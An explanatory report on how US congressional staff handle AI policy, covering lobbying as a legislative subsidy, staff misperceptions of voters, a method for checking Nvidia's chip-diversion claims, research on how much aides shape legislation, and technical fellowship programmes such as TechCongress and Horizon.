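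Kosar says members could fund OTA whenever they liked but do not seem to want to. Voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so members see little reward in asking for more. Graves adds that Congress relies less on its committees than it did in the 1990s, and OTA worked mainly for committees. If party leaders decide whether a bill passes, a careful study for the committee may reach fewer people who can act on it.

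### Lobbying as a subsidy

Companies and advocacy groups do some of the analysis that Congress does not pay for. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million combined. Together they spent slightly more than OTA's last annual budget in today's money, though much of Meta's and Google's spending went to subjects other than AI. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) writes that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which implies about 357 lobbyists. Moran works for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence.

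In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists help allied legislators do more of what those legislators already want to do. This would explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. That time would be wasted if lobbyists were trying to change votes, by persuasion or with campaign money, as people often assume.

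In their theory, a legislator cares about several subjects but has limited staff time. A lobbyist provides policy analysis, political intelligence and labour on one of them, which works like a matching grant. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week to divide between AI and farming, and a company supplies *s* hours of useful work for every hour, *a*, that the office spends on AI. The total work on AI is then:

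total work on AI = (1 + *s*) × *a*

If the office spends 20 hours on AI and the company matches them (*s* = 1), the office gets 40 hours of AI work and still has 20 for farming. An office that spends no time on AI gets no help at any matching rate, so the company has little reason to approach it. With the match, each hour of AI work takes only half an hour of the office's own time, while an hour of farming work still takes a full hour. The member may therefore choose to do more on AI without having changed any opinion about it.

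The theory fits Anthropic's explanation that it had shown its draft bill to a few offices already working on the issue. It also explains why an aide may not notice any pressure, since the lobbyist agrees with the member, returns calls and saves the aide hours of work. The advice is biased because the aide does not hear from opponents of the member's position, who are putting their effort into other offices. Groups with money can also provide more help, so their allies get more done than equally committed members whose supporters are poor.

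Lobbyists do sometimes try to change minds. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the Trump administration for months before it agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers. But Huang was lobbying the executive branch over a decision worth billions of dollars to one company. Hall and Deardorff's account seems more useful for understanding a legislative assistant's ordinary work.

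### What staff get wrong about constituents

Relying on a narrow set of contacts could also distort aides' beliefs about voters. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested this in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). In 2016 they asked 101 senior aides to estimate how many of their constituents supported five policies, including background checks for gun buyers, limits on carbon emissions and a higher minimum wage. They compared the answers with estimates of opinion in each state or district, based on a large national survey.

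The aides often misjudged constituents' opinions by a wide margin. About nine in ten underestimated support for background checks. Democratic aides were more accurate than Republican aides by about 13 percentage points on average across the five policies. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors, and aides of both parties tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. In an experiment within the survey, aides were more likely to treat letters about a bill as a sign of constituents' opinions when the letters came from employees of a large company than when they came from ordinary constituents.

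Only about one in ten of the aides the researchers contacted took part, and those who did may not be typical. The link with business groups is a correlation, so aides who already misjudged their constituents may have preferred to meet those groups. Polls are also an imperfect standard. In November 2016, Maine's voters narrowly rejected a ballot measure to extend background checks, even though polls had long shown broad support. An aide who gave a low figure may have been thinking of how constituents would vote after a campaign.

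*The People Think What I Think* (2024), a later study by Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira, suggests that the errors do not always lean conservative. It surveyed lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and other unelected people in politics, who misjudged the public about as badly, but mostly by assuming that it agreed with them. Hearing from a wider range of groups may therefore help less than looking up a poll.

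A field experiment shows that a caller's identity also affects access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local members of the group. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were campaign donors and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they were told the attendees were donors. The experiment involved one group and one issue, and it measured who got a meeting rather than what the office did afterwards. Still, if donors meet the chief of staff and other constituents meet a junior aide, the donors' arguments start with a better chance of influencing the office.

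None of this research included questions about AI, but an office that hears mainly from AI companies could make a similar mistake about what voters want. Published polling is an easy way to check. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in November 2026 said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. An aide would need other poll questions to learn which rules those voters wanted.

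### Science as support for a settled position

Even neutral advice may arrive after the member has made up their mind. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, by Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, distinguishes two uses of science. An office uses science substantively when it is still deciding what to do, and strategically when it wants support for a position it already holds. The study covered legislative staff and the science and engineering fellows who worked beside them for a year, mostly in members' personal offices.

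The fellows and other congressional staff both used science more often to support settled positions than to make new decisions. The researchers had expected the fellows to use it for decisions more often than other staff did, because the fellows were trained scientists and had more time to explore a subject. The fellows did find scientific information easier to use, but they split their use between the two purposes in almost the same proportions as other staff. The researchers concluded that the structure and culture of Congress limit what expertise can change.

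Staff also found it harder to use science for a new decision. They reported more trouble with lack of time, contacts and access, and with material that was hard to follow. The subsidy theory would predict this, because an advocacy group will supply helpful studies free to an office that has taken a side, while an undecided office has to find its own.

The study relied on what staff and fellows said about their own work, and it focused on energy, environment and science policy, where many positions have been fixed for years. AI may be different because more members are still undecided. Strategic use of evidence is not always a fault, since a member who needs evidence for a speech now may have studied it carefully five years ago. The lesson for aides is to bring in experts while they are still writing the policy memo, before the member has announced a position.

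The two parties also draw on different research. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from ideological think tanks. Committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those under Republican control, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times more likely than right-leaning ones. Of the papers that committees cited at least twice, 31% were cited by both parties. If party had made no difference, the figure would have been about 59%.

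Some of this reflects different priorities, but the gap remained when the researchers matched documents on the same subject. They describe two think tank papers on the minimum wage. The left-leaning paper cited research on who gains from an increase, while the right-leaning one cited research almost entirely on lost jobs. The papers cited 62 studies between them, and only one appeared in both. An aide who read only one paper would have found it well sourced but missed the other side's evidence.

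A citation does not show that a study influenced anyone, and Furnas and colleagues caution that citing less science does not necessarily mean using less evidence. They also surveyed about 3,500 people in politics and public service, including congressional staff. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. A report from the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body, may therefore settle a question in one office and have little influence in another. An aide in the second office might do better to find an engineer or a retired military officer who can confirm the same facts.

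### Checking a claim from an interested party

Suppose an aide had to advise a member on the Chip Security Act in June 2025. The United States bars the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China, and the act would require a way to check where exported chips are. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Bloomberg News that there was no need to worry. The aide could test his claim in seven steps.

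1. Write down the exact claim and what depends on it. Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025). He gave two reasons: Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tonnes, and its customers know the rules and monitor themselves. If he was right, the act would impose a cost to solve a problem that did not exist.

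2. Separate the things the claim could mean. "No evidence" might mean that nobody diverts chips, that nobody has caught anyone doing it, or that Nvidia has not. Only the first would make the act pointless.

3. Ask what the speaker knows and what they could gain. Nvidia knows who buys its chips but may know much less about what happens after a resale. It had $17 billion of revenue from China in its last full fiscal year, about 13% of the total, so stricter controls could be expensive. This is a reason to check the claim, not to assume it is false. On other questions, such as whether a chip can report its location reliably, Nvidia's engineers may be the best source available.

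4. Test the reasons. Two tonnes is a lot for a suitcase but ordinary for a freight company, and smugglers can declare a false destination. Nvidia also sold older and smaller systems. And a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad without moving anything across a border.

5. Find evidence from people with different interests. Singapore had charged three men that February with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that favours strong export controls, published an estimate that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Such a wide range shows how little anyone knew about the scale. The aide could also ask CRS for a list of known cases and the Commerce Department how many inspectors it had.

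6. Take the evidence back to the company. The aide can ask Nvidia which of the cases it disputes and how it checks where a chip goes after the first sale. A precise answer would be worth having, and a general statement about the company's commitment to compliance would suggest that it had none. The think tank should get an equally awkward question about how it reached its upper figure.

7. Tell the member how sure the office is. The note might read:

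> Nvidia says there is no evidence that its chips are being diverted to China. We think this is wrong because there are credible cases of diversion, though no one has a reliable count. The case for the bill now depends on whether location checks would work and what they would cost. Nvidia knows more about this than we do, so we have asked an independent chip engineer to review its answer.

Later evidence supports that advice. In June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee published a letter to Nvidia that cited Huang's claim alongside Justice Department cases from December 2025 and March 2026 over the alleged smuggling of AI technology to China. At the committee's hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026),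 he made a narrower claim than in 2025, saying he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That could be true even if smugglers had taken many chips, which is why the second step matters.

The same steps give a more mixed result for Huang's other main argument, that export controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese companies. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. The research firm IDC later put it at 34% for the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The two figures cover different periods, and Huang may have meant new sales of Nvidia's best chips. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included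 smuggled ones.

IDC's other numbers help Huang's case. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000 chips, while those of its largest Chinese rival, Huawei, rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Total shipments grew by roughly 5%, so other companies' chips more than replaced the ones Nvidia did not sell. But the controls exist to limit China's computing power rather than to protect Nvidia's sales, and a count of chips does not measure that power. China's government was also pushing its companies to buy domestic chips, so American policy was not the only cause. An aide could tell the member that Chinese chip makers have grown quickly under the controls, but should leave out Huang's figure of zero.

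## How much staff change what Congress produces

Public records show little of an aide's work on a bill, and nothing of the times an aide talks a member out of repeating a misleading figure. A researcher can count the bills an office introduced and see how far each one got, but can't see which of fifteen employees did the work, or whether the member would have introduced the same bills with different staff.

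It is hard to measure how much staff matter by comparing offices. If offices with highly regarded staff introduced twice as many bills as the rest, the difference might be due to the staff or to the members themselves. Some ambitious members would introduce many bills whoever worked for them, and able aides may seek out those members because the work is more interesting. A simple comparison would then overstate the aides' effect.

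Researchers have tried to get around this by studying what happens when an office gains, loses or shares staff. The most direct attempt is Kao and Ji's study of personal offices in the House.

### Following aides from office to office

The House publishes its payroll every quarter. From 2.9 million payments made between 2016 and 2022, Kao and Ji identified about 15,000 personal staffers, who worked for 732 representatives. About 2,800 of the staffers changed offices, and those moves make an estimate possible.

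Economists call this a mover design and have often used it to study pay. If a worker's pay stays high after a change of employer, the worker probably explains more of it than the firm does. Bills are harder because a whole team produces them and nobody records each person's part. Kao and Ji therefore assumed that an office's output is a sum:

bills from an office in a quarter = contributions of everyone on its staff + a constant contribution from the office + an effect common to all offices that quarter + chance

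The office's constant contribution includes the member and anything else that stays the same, such as the district. The quarterly effect accounts for periods when every office slows down, such as before an election. The researchers then estimated the contributions that best fit all the offices and quarters at once.

Two invented offices show the logic. Office A produces 24 bills a quarter and Office B produces 12. Maya, a legislative assistant, leaves A for B. Before either office makes another change, A's output falls to 21 and B's rises to 15, which suggests that Maya contributes about three bills a quarter. A single move could mislead, since B might have had a busy quarter anyway, but thousands of moves allow some of these accidents to cancel out. Once other moves have supplied estimates for the other aides, the original gap between the offices might break down like this:

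| | Office A | Office B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Member and office | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total bills a quarter | 24 | 12 | 12 |

staff share of the gap = 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 42%

If A had simply been a productive office that attracted good people, it would have kept producing 24 bills after Maya left. The design is less able to rule out that B's member had already decided to legislate more and hired Maya for that reason, in which case some of the extra bills would have come without her.

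Kao and Ji found no sign that offices' output was already changing before an aide moved. That makes a slow build-up unlikely, although a sudden decision would not show up in this test. They also tried to predict moves from events largely outside an aide's control, such as an employer losing an election. This raised the estimated staff share to about 85%, but the estimate was so imprecise that they use it only as a rough check on the direction of any bias.

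### What the moves show

In the authors' simplest calculation, staff accounted for 49% of the gap between offices with above-median and below-median output (95% confidence interval: 42% to 59%). A Bayesian version gave 37%. It assumes that staff contributions follow a common distribution, which moderates extreme estimates for individuals. The authors summarise these and other results as "at least 40%", although the Bayesian estimate is slightly lower.

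Both calculations leave out aides who never changed offices, so their work counts as the member's. When Kao and Ji added these aides to the Bayesian model, the staff share rose to 63%. This estimate depends on the assumption that their contributions follow the same distribution as those of aides who moved, which is doubtful. Aides who moved spent about a third of their careers in legislative jobs, compared with about a fifth for the others, and stayed in Congress nearly twice as long.

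An office's output changed in the quarter an aide arrived and showed no lasting effect after the aide left. As a stricter test, the researchers estimated each aide's contribution from odd-numbered quarters and looked for it in the even-numbered ones. They could use an office's output alone to tell roughly when an aide had joined.

Most aides made almost no difference to the number of bills, which is unsurprising because many answer mail or manage the schedule. A small minority contributed a great deal, and a handful contributed as much as a typical member. The same person contributed three to four times as much in most legislative jobs as in the office's other jobs, but only about 30% as much as chief of staff. Chiefs have an office to run, so their lower contribution doesn't necessarily mean they are bad at legislation, but promoting a good drafter can leave them less time to draft bills.

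More productive aides also left Congress sooner, by about five months for each standard deviation in estimated productivity. Moving an office from the bottom quarter to the top quarter of ethnic diversity was associated with only a slight increase in bills, less than 1% of a standard deviation.

### What the 40% does not cover

The figure applies to differences between whole teams. In the invented example, B would have to exchange its entire staff for A's to gain the five bills, and hiring one good assistant would deliver only part of that gain. Staff account for about 40% of the gap in output between offices, not 40% of the bills.

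The measure of output is also looser than the phrase "bills written" suggests, because Kao and Ji counted the bills on which a member was an original co-sponsor. The co-sponsors' offices may have written a bill together, but a member can also sign at introduction because a colleague asked. The average office had 16.3 such bills a quarter, while members of the 118th Congress each introduced only about four a quarter. The periods differ, but so wide a gap suggests that other offices led most of the bills counted.

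An aide with many friends on Capitol Hill could therefore add several bills to an office's total without drafting any of them. This may help explain why new aides had an effect within a single quarter, even though a complicated bill can take much longer to write. Persuading a member to join a colleague's bill is a form of influence, but it takes different skills from writing a workable reporting requirement.

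The estimates vary more at later stages. The simple calculation put the staff share at 20% to 25% for bills that left committee or passed the House, two stages where committee staff and party leaders do more of the work. For bills that became law, it put the share at about 40%. The Bayesian estimates were higher, at 44% for those two stages and 53% for laws. Few bills become law, so the estimates for laws depend on a small number of successes.

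The evidence on important bills is weaker still. The paper's text reports a staff share of roughly 40% for an index that gives major bills more weight, but its appendix gives 14%, with an interval from below zero to 36%. The Bayesian model's estimate for the same index is 29%. Estimates for two other measures of importance were near 40%. Staff probably affect major legislation as well as minor bills, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

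The method also defines staff effects broadly. If a lobbyist keeps supplying an aide with drafts after the aide changes jobs, the method counts the lobbyist's work as the aide's. It also rates an aide who talks a member out of sponsoring a bad bill as less productive than one who lets the member sponsor it.

### Strong staff and strong members

The sum used so far assumes that good staff can make up for a weak member, since Maya adds three bills wherever she works. Kao and Ji relaxed that assumption and estimated from the data how easily staff talent and member talent can replace each other.

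Within a team, aides turned out to be close substitutes, so an office does about as well with one outstanding aide as with several good ones whose contributions add up to the same total. Staff and members were closer to complements, which means that each makes the other more useful. The estimated relationship is near the one economists call Cobb–Douglas, in which the two inputs multiply instead of adding. A simplified version is:

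bills = √(staff skill × member skill)

Suppose an office replaces a staff team of skill 4 with one of skill 9. Output rises from 2 bills to 3 if the member's skill is 1, and from 6 to 9 if the member's skill is 9. Output grows by half in both cases, but the more skilled member gains three bills and the less skilled member gains only one.

"Skill" here means whatever raises an office's bill count, so it includes interest as well as ability. A brilliant member who cares mainly about constituent service would score low. So a capable aide adds most in the office of a member who is already active in legislating, and adds little for one who does not want to legislate.

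Members seem to consider staff's effect on legislation when they hire. Kao and Ji examined about 10 million possible swaps of legislative staff and found only 897 that would have left both offices better off, given what the aides earned. That test assumes an office could buy an extra bill with $50,000 of interns' time, so the exact number means little. The very low total still suggests outsiders should not expect to find many obvious mismatches between aides and offices.

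### Whose politics the bills reflect

Staff could also change what bills do. To test this, Kao and Ji used DW-Nominate, a standard method that places members and votes on a map based on who votes with whom. The map's first dimension runs from left to right, and the second captures some of the voting patterns that the first does not explain.

For each bill that reached a recorded vote, the method estimates the point on the map that separates supporters from opponents. The researchers averaged these points across the bills an office had co-sponsored. They treated the average as a blend of the member's views and the staff's, giving more weight to people who contributed more bills.

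Members accounted for about 70% of the left–right differences between offices, and for essentially all of the differences within each party. The staff share within parties was negative, at −22%, which implies that aides pulled their members' bills towards the party's middle. For example, Representative Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, produced some of the most conservative bills in the House, while his staff were close to the middle of Republican staff. The researchers suggest that aides can be more moderate because they do not face voters. In support, they found that a district's 2016 vote for Trump predicted its member's position much better than the staff's.

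The evidence for a moderating effect weakened when the researchers also estimated bills' positions from their co-sponsors. They did this because the point that divides supporters from opponents is not the same as the position of the bill itself. With these estimates, the staff share fell to 1.5% across all offices and −3.8% within parties, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. This strengthens the finding that members drive the left–right differences but leaves little evidence that staff have a moderating effect.

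Another check gives reason for caution about the method. If it works, members' estimated positions when writing bills should resemble their votes. The two had a weak positive relationship on the left–right dimension among Republicans, but the researchers detected none among Democrats.

On the second dimension, staff accounted for 78% of the differences across all offices and 84% within parties. Kao and Ji conclude that aides have the most influence on issues outside the usual partisan disputes. AI safety might look like such an issue, because Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored several of the main bills.

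The figure of roughly 80% is a poor guide to AI legislation, however. The second dimension captures voting patterns that the first leaves unexplained, and the paper acknowledges that scholars have found it hard to interpret. In earlier periods it often reflected splits within the parties over civil rights. A bill can win support from both parties without involving the second dimension at all. The estimate also covers only bills that received a recorded vote, and its data end in 2022, before Congress had begun most of its work on advanced AI. The more general idea that members leave aides more room where neither voters nor party leaders have fixed a position does carry over. It is plausible for the wording of an incident-reporting rule but much less so for a vote on preemption, which both parties' leaders and many outside groups now watch closely.

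### Experienced aides

Most other studies use the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which measures how far a member's own bills get. It combines fifteen counts of those bills, one for each of five stages, from introduction to enactment, at each of three levels of importance. The average member scores 1. According to the political scientists who devised it, an extra point roughly equals steering one more major bill into law.

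In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) compared these scores with the number of years that House members' legislative aides had worked in Congress. Their main models cover 1997 to 2013 and compare each member with the same member at other times, so a member who is always energetic does not distort the result, but one who becomes more ambitious and hires an experienced aide at the same time still could.

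| Members | Five more years of experience, added up across the legislative staff | Five more years for the longest-serving legislative aide |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% higher score (not clearly above zero) | 17% higher |
| Committee chairs | 14% higher | 36% higher |
| Members who are not chairs | 2% higher (not clearly above zero) | 14% higher |
| First-term members | 11% higher | No separate estimate |

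An average office's legislative aides had about 12 years of experience between them, so hiring one person with five years is enough to make the change in the first column. But for the change in the second column, the office's most senior legislative aide, who had typically served just under five years, would need to have served about ten.

Second-term members also gained from experienced staff, but third- and fourth-term members did not. The results for new members are less certain than the others. Crosson and colleagues had too few terms of data on newcomers to compare each member's performance over time, so the apparent gain may arise because ambitious newcomers were more likely to hire experienced staff. The confidence interval for first-term members is also wide, running from just above zero to 21%.

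Having a larger legislative staff or spending more on it was not associated with a higher score. The authors conclude that Congress would gain more from keeping its most experienced aides than from hiring more people or raising everyone's pay.

Senate committees show a similar division by rank. Ommundsen (2023), in *The Institution's Knowledge*, found that committees with more experienced senior staff were more productive, while those with more experienced junior staff were less productive. She recommends that committee leaders look for experience when filling senior posts but not general or administrative ones. A long-serving junior aide may be someone nobody wanted to promote, in which case experience itself would not be causing the lower productivity.

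### Shared aides and lost staff

If aides carry their methods and opinions with them, two members who have employed the same person should behave more alike. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) tested this in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, which covers the seven Congresses from 1997 to 2011. They linked two members if an aide had worked for both in the current Congress or the two before it. They then tested whether linked members were more similar than their party, seniority, committee posts and other characteristics would predict.

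Members who had shared a chief of staff, legislative director or other senior aide were slightly more alike in effectiveness. If the members linked to a representative scored one point higher on average, the representative's own expected score was 0.043 points higher. When the researchers added links through ordinary policy aides, the effect shrank to 0.013 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

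Voting showed the opposite pattern. Senior aides alone made no difference, but for senior and policy aides together the coefficient was 0.028, meaning that a member whose linked colleagues were a full point more conservative would vote 0.028 points more conservatively. A full point is a very large distance on this scale, where the standard deviation among Democrats in one Congress was 0.47. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that senior aides manage negotiations while policy aides advise on the hundreds of minor votes. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not firmly predict beforehand which group would matter for which outcome.

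Like-minded members might hire the same kind of aide. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with administrative and other staff who had little say over policy, and found no effect. They also tested pairs of members who would share a senior aide only in a later Congress. Those future links should not affect present behaviour, and their overall coefficient of 0.027 was not clearly different from zero. But its uncertainty interval included the main estimate of 0.043, and the researchers warn against reading their results as entirely causal.

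The results for individual Congresses strengthen that warning. The largest effect on effectiveness, 0.193, was in the Congress of 2003 to 2005, but links that had not yet formed gave an even larger coefficient, 0.215, in the same Congress. Similar members seem to have been hiring from the same pool, at least in that Congress.

Many members lost staff against their will in 1995, which provides a different kind of test. Until then, some caucuses had official status as legislative service organisations, which let them use House money and offices to employ full-time policy staff. The new Republican majority abolished that status within days of taking over. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, a summary by the researcher who studied the change, reports that the leaders of these groups then became less effective than similar colleagues in their own party. Leaders of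 the Democratic Study Group, for example, lost much of their advantage in getting bills out of committee.

The leaders did not choose to lose these aides, so a change in their ambitions is an unlikely explanation. But they lost an organisation and its offices as well as its employees. Democrats also lost their House majority in the same month, which may have hurt well-connected Democrats more than others. The researcher accounted for members' positions of influence, but the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

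### Where the estimates conflict

The 1995 result seems to contradict Crosson and colleagues, who found no gain from a larger staff. The most likely explanation is that the caucuses employed policy specialists who served many members, while an ordinary office that expands may add a junior generalist. If so, the kind of aide affects what Congress produces more than the number of aides does.

The studies conflict more sharply on experience. Kao and Ji detected no gain in an aide's productivity from time spent in Congress, whereas the older study linked having a long-serving aide to a markedly higher score. The difference may come partly from what each team measured. A second-year aide can add a member's name to a bill as easily as a tenth-year aide, but getting a bill through committee depends more on knowing procedure and people. Kao and Ji's estimate was also imprecise, and they note that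 it agrees with the earlier finding of no clear benefit for the average member.

The same distinction helps explain the findings about chiefs of staff. They contributed least to the number of bills, but they belong to the senior group whose moves between offices were associated with similar effectiveness. They may write little and still help a bill advance by negotiating with other offices.

The results on what remains after an aide leaves are harder to reconcile. Montgomery and Nyhan assume that aides have a lasting effect on their former offices, but Kao and Ji looked for one and found none. Montgomery and Nyhan's result could still hold if former colleagues keep cooperating, since that would make two offices more alike without raising the output of either. Otherwise, Kao and Ji's finding is a reason to discount it.

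The studies' findings also seem to conflict on which members benefit. Complementarity implies that good staff help strong members most, and the large gains for committee chairs fit that. The gains for newcomers look more like staff making up for a member's weakness, but they are large only in percentage terms, because new members start from such a low score. Five more years of total staff experience went with an extra 0.07 points for a first-term member and 0.67 points for a chair.

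Together, the estimates show that aides are not interchangeable, but they give little support to the idea that aides set a member's politics. None of the researchers measured technical knowledge, so the estimates provide much less evidence about its value. The studies define "experience" as years on a congressional payroll, so a machine-learning engineer who joined an office after twenty years in industry would count as having none.

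## Placing technical experts in congressional offices

An experienced engineer who has never worked in Congress can join a congressional office as a fellow. An outside organisation usually pays the fellow's salary for a year or two, so the office gets a specialist without spending its own budget.

TechCongress, a nonprofit that runs one of these programmes, has placed 140 technologists in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*. Its founder, Travis Moore, worked for a House Democrat for six years and found it hard to reach experts when complicated technology questions came up. He modelled TechCongress on a programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. People in Washington generally liked the idea, but most people he asked in the technology industry doubted anyone would give up a high salary for it.

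### How a placement works

The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces the call for 2027 fellows, which describes each step.

Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. They need to know a technology but do not need policy experience. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of work experience and no PhD, can be placed only at think tanks.

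From January to March the new fellows train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their existing jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting policy specialists. TechCongress also teaches its fellows how to plan a committee hearing and how the culture of a personal office differs from that of a committee. Both courses are mainly about government because the fellows are expected to have the technical knowledge already.

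Matching follows in April and May. Each fellow chooses which offices to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. The office then decides whether to make an offer, so a programme cannot place an expert in an office that does not want one. Nearly all fellows find a host, and most get several offers.

Fellows usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays them, but the host supervises and directs their work. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellow and the host decide together what the fellow works on. Some fellows spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress, or the reverse.

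### What it costs

Horizon will pay most 2027 fellows a base salary of $130,000. Senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience, will get $190,000 or more. Each fellow will also receive $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A fellow with a $130,000 salary therefore costs about $150,000 a year, before moving expenses and Horizon's own costs. That fellow would earn more than the typical House legislative director, who might well be the fellow's supervisor.

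The full cost per fellow is harder to estimate. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Horizon now has more than 100 fellows and alumni, which suggests a cost of roughly $300,000 each. The true figure could be lower, because Horizon also runs workshops and a career website and may not have spent all the money, or higher, because later grants probably paid for some of those fellows.

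### How the programmes compare

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also runs fellowships in Congress. In 2023 it sent six AI specialists to the Senate for a year, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). They came from universities, federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google. The party figures for TechCongress in the table come from its *Where They're Serving*, and those for Horizon come from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

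| Programme | Term in Congress | Democratic offices | Republican offices | Party not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, 2026 fellows | One year | 8 | 6 | 1 (House Appropriations Committee) |
| Horizon, all fellows to late 2025 | One year, with a possible second | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| AAAS, 2023 AI fellows | One year | 3 | 2 | 1 (Senate Banking Committee) |

All three programmes work with both parties, but some offices take fellows repeatedly. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, each hosted an AAAS AI fellow in 2023 and a TechCongress fellow in 2026. Members who already care about technology have the most reason to ask for a technologist. If good staff add most in active members' offices, as Kao and Ji's estimates suggest, placing fellows there may be sensible, but it leaves other offices without help.

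The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration. Participants in its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship therefore know their member and the procedure before they learn about AI. Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce everywhere in Congress, "but especially on the right". He has an interest in saying so, since his organisation trains conservatives. Training existing staff also avoids a problem with bringing in outsiders, because a Republican member may trust a newcomer whose salary comes from a foundation less than an aide who has worked in the office for three years.

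### What happens afterwards

Horizon says more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. Moore puts the figure for TechCongress at two-thirds, counting public service and nonprofits. The definitions differ, so the figures do not show that Horizon keeps more people in government. Neither figure measures how many stay in Congress, which matters most to an office that has just spent a year training someone.

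It is also unclear how many alumni would have gone into policy without a fellowship. Lars Erik Schonander, a former TechCongress fellow, was already briefing congressional staff for a think tank when he applied. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that every Horizon fellow it interviewed said the programme had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, though people tend to speak well of a programme that gave them a start. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon but concluded that it was too early to evaluate the effect on careers with confidence.

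### What fellows have contributed

Fellows' contributions to bills are as hard to isolate as those of other aides. In 2019 Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress hoping to work on consumer protection, and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. Roll Call reports that in 2020 she worked on a bill to extend broadband to underserved areas and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. The article does not specify which provisions or findings were hers, and a Speaker has other staff and other reasons to pursue both subjects. Houed said that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority mattered more than having good ideas.

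Schonander spent his year with the Senate Small Business Committee, working under Joni Ernst of Iowa, now its chair. He helped write proposals to renew the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which spends billions of dollars on turning science into commercial products. The committee would probably have considered renewing such a large programme without him, so if he had any effect, it was more likely on the details of the proposals than on the decision to write them.

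A third example concerns AI chips, though the fellow's role is unconfirmed. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow while his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's were writing letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the act and got no answer. The timing is weak evidence that the fellow did, because an office already planning to work on chips would have had a good reason to take the fellow.

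Kao and Ji's method cannot measure what fellows paid by outside organisations contribute, because the House payroll leaves them out. If such a fellow helps an office introduce three more bills, the method will attribute those bills to the member or to other aides.

Fellows may also contribute less than their qualifications suggest, since Akerlof and colleagues found that fellows used science to support settled positions about as often as other staff did. They may still help with tasks that don't require changing anyone's mind, such as noticing when a bill's definition leaves out the models it is meant to cover.

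### Where an expert is most useful

Ten of TechCongress's fifteen 2026 placements were in personal offices and five were on committees. A committee expert can work on the text that members will vote on and brief everyone on their party's side of the committee. A fellow in a personal office can help write a bill from the start and may be the only person there who understands the technology, but the bill's sponsor often cannot make a committee act on it. For the AI safety bills of 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee would have been an especially useful place for an expert. None of the fifteen worked for that committee, the House Science Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee, although Horizon has placed fellows with Senate Commerce.

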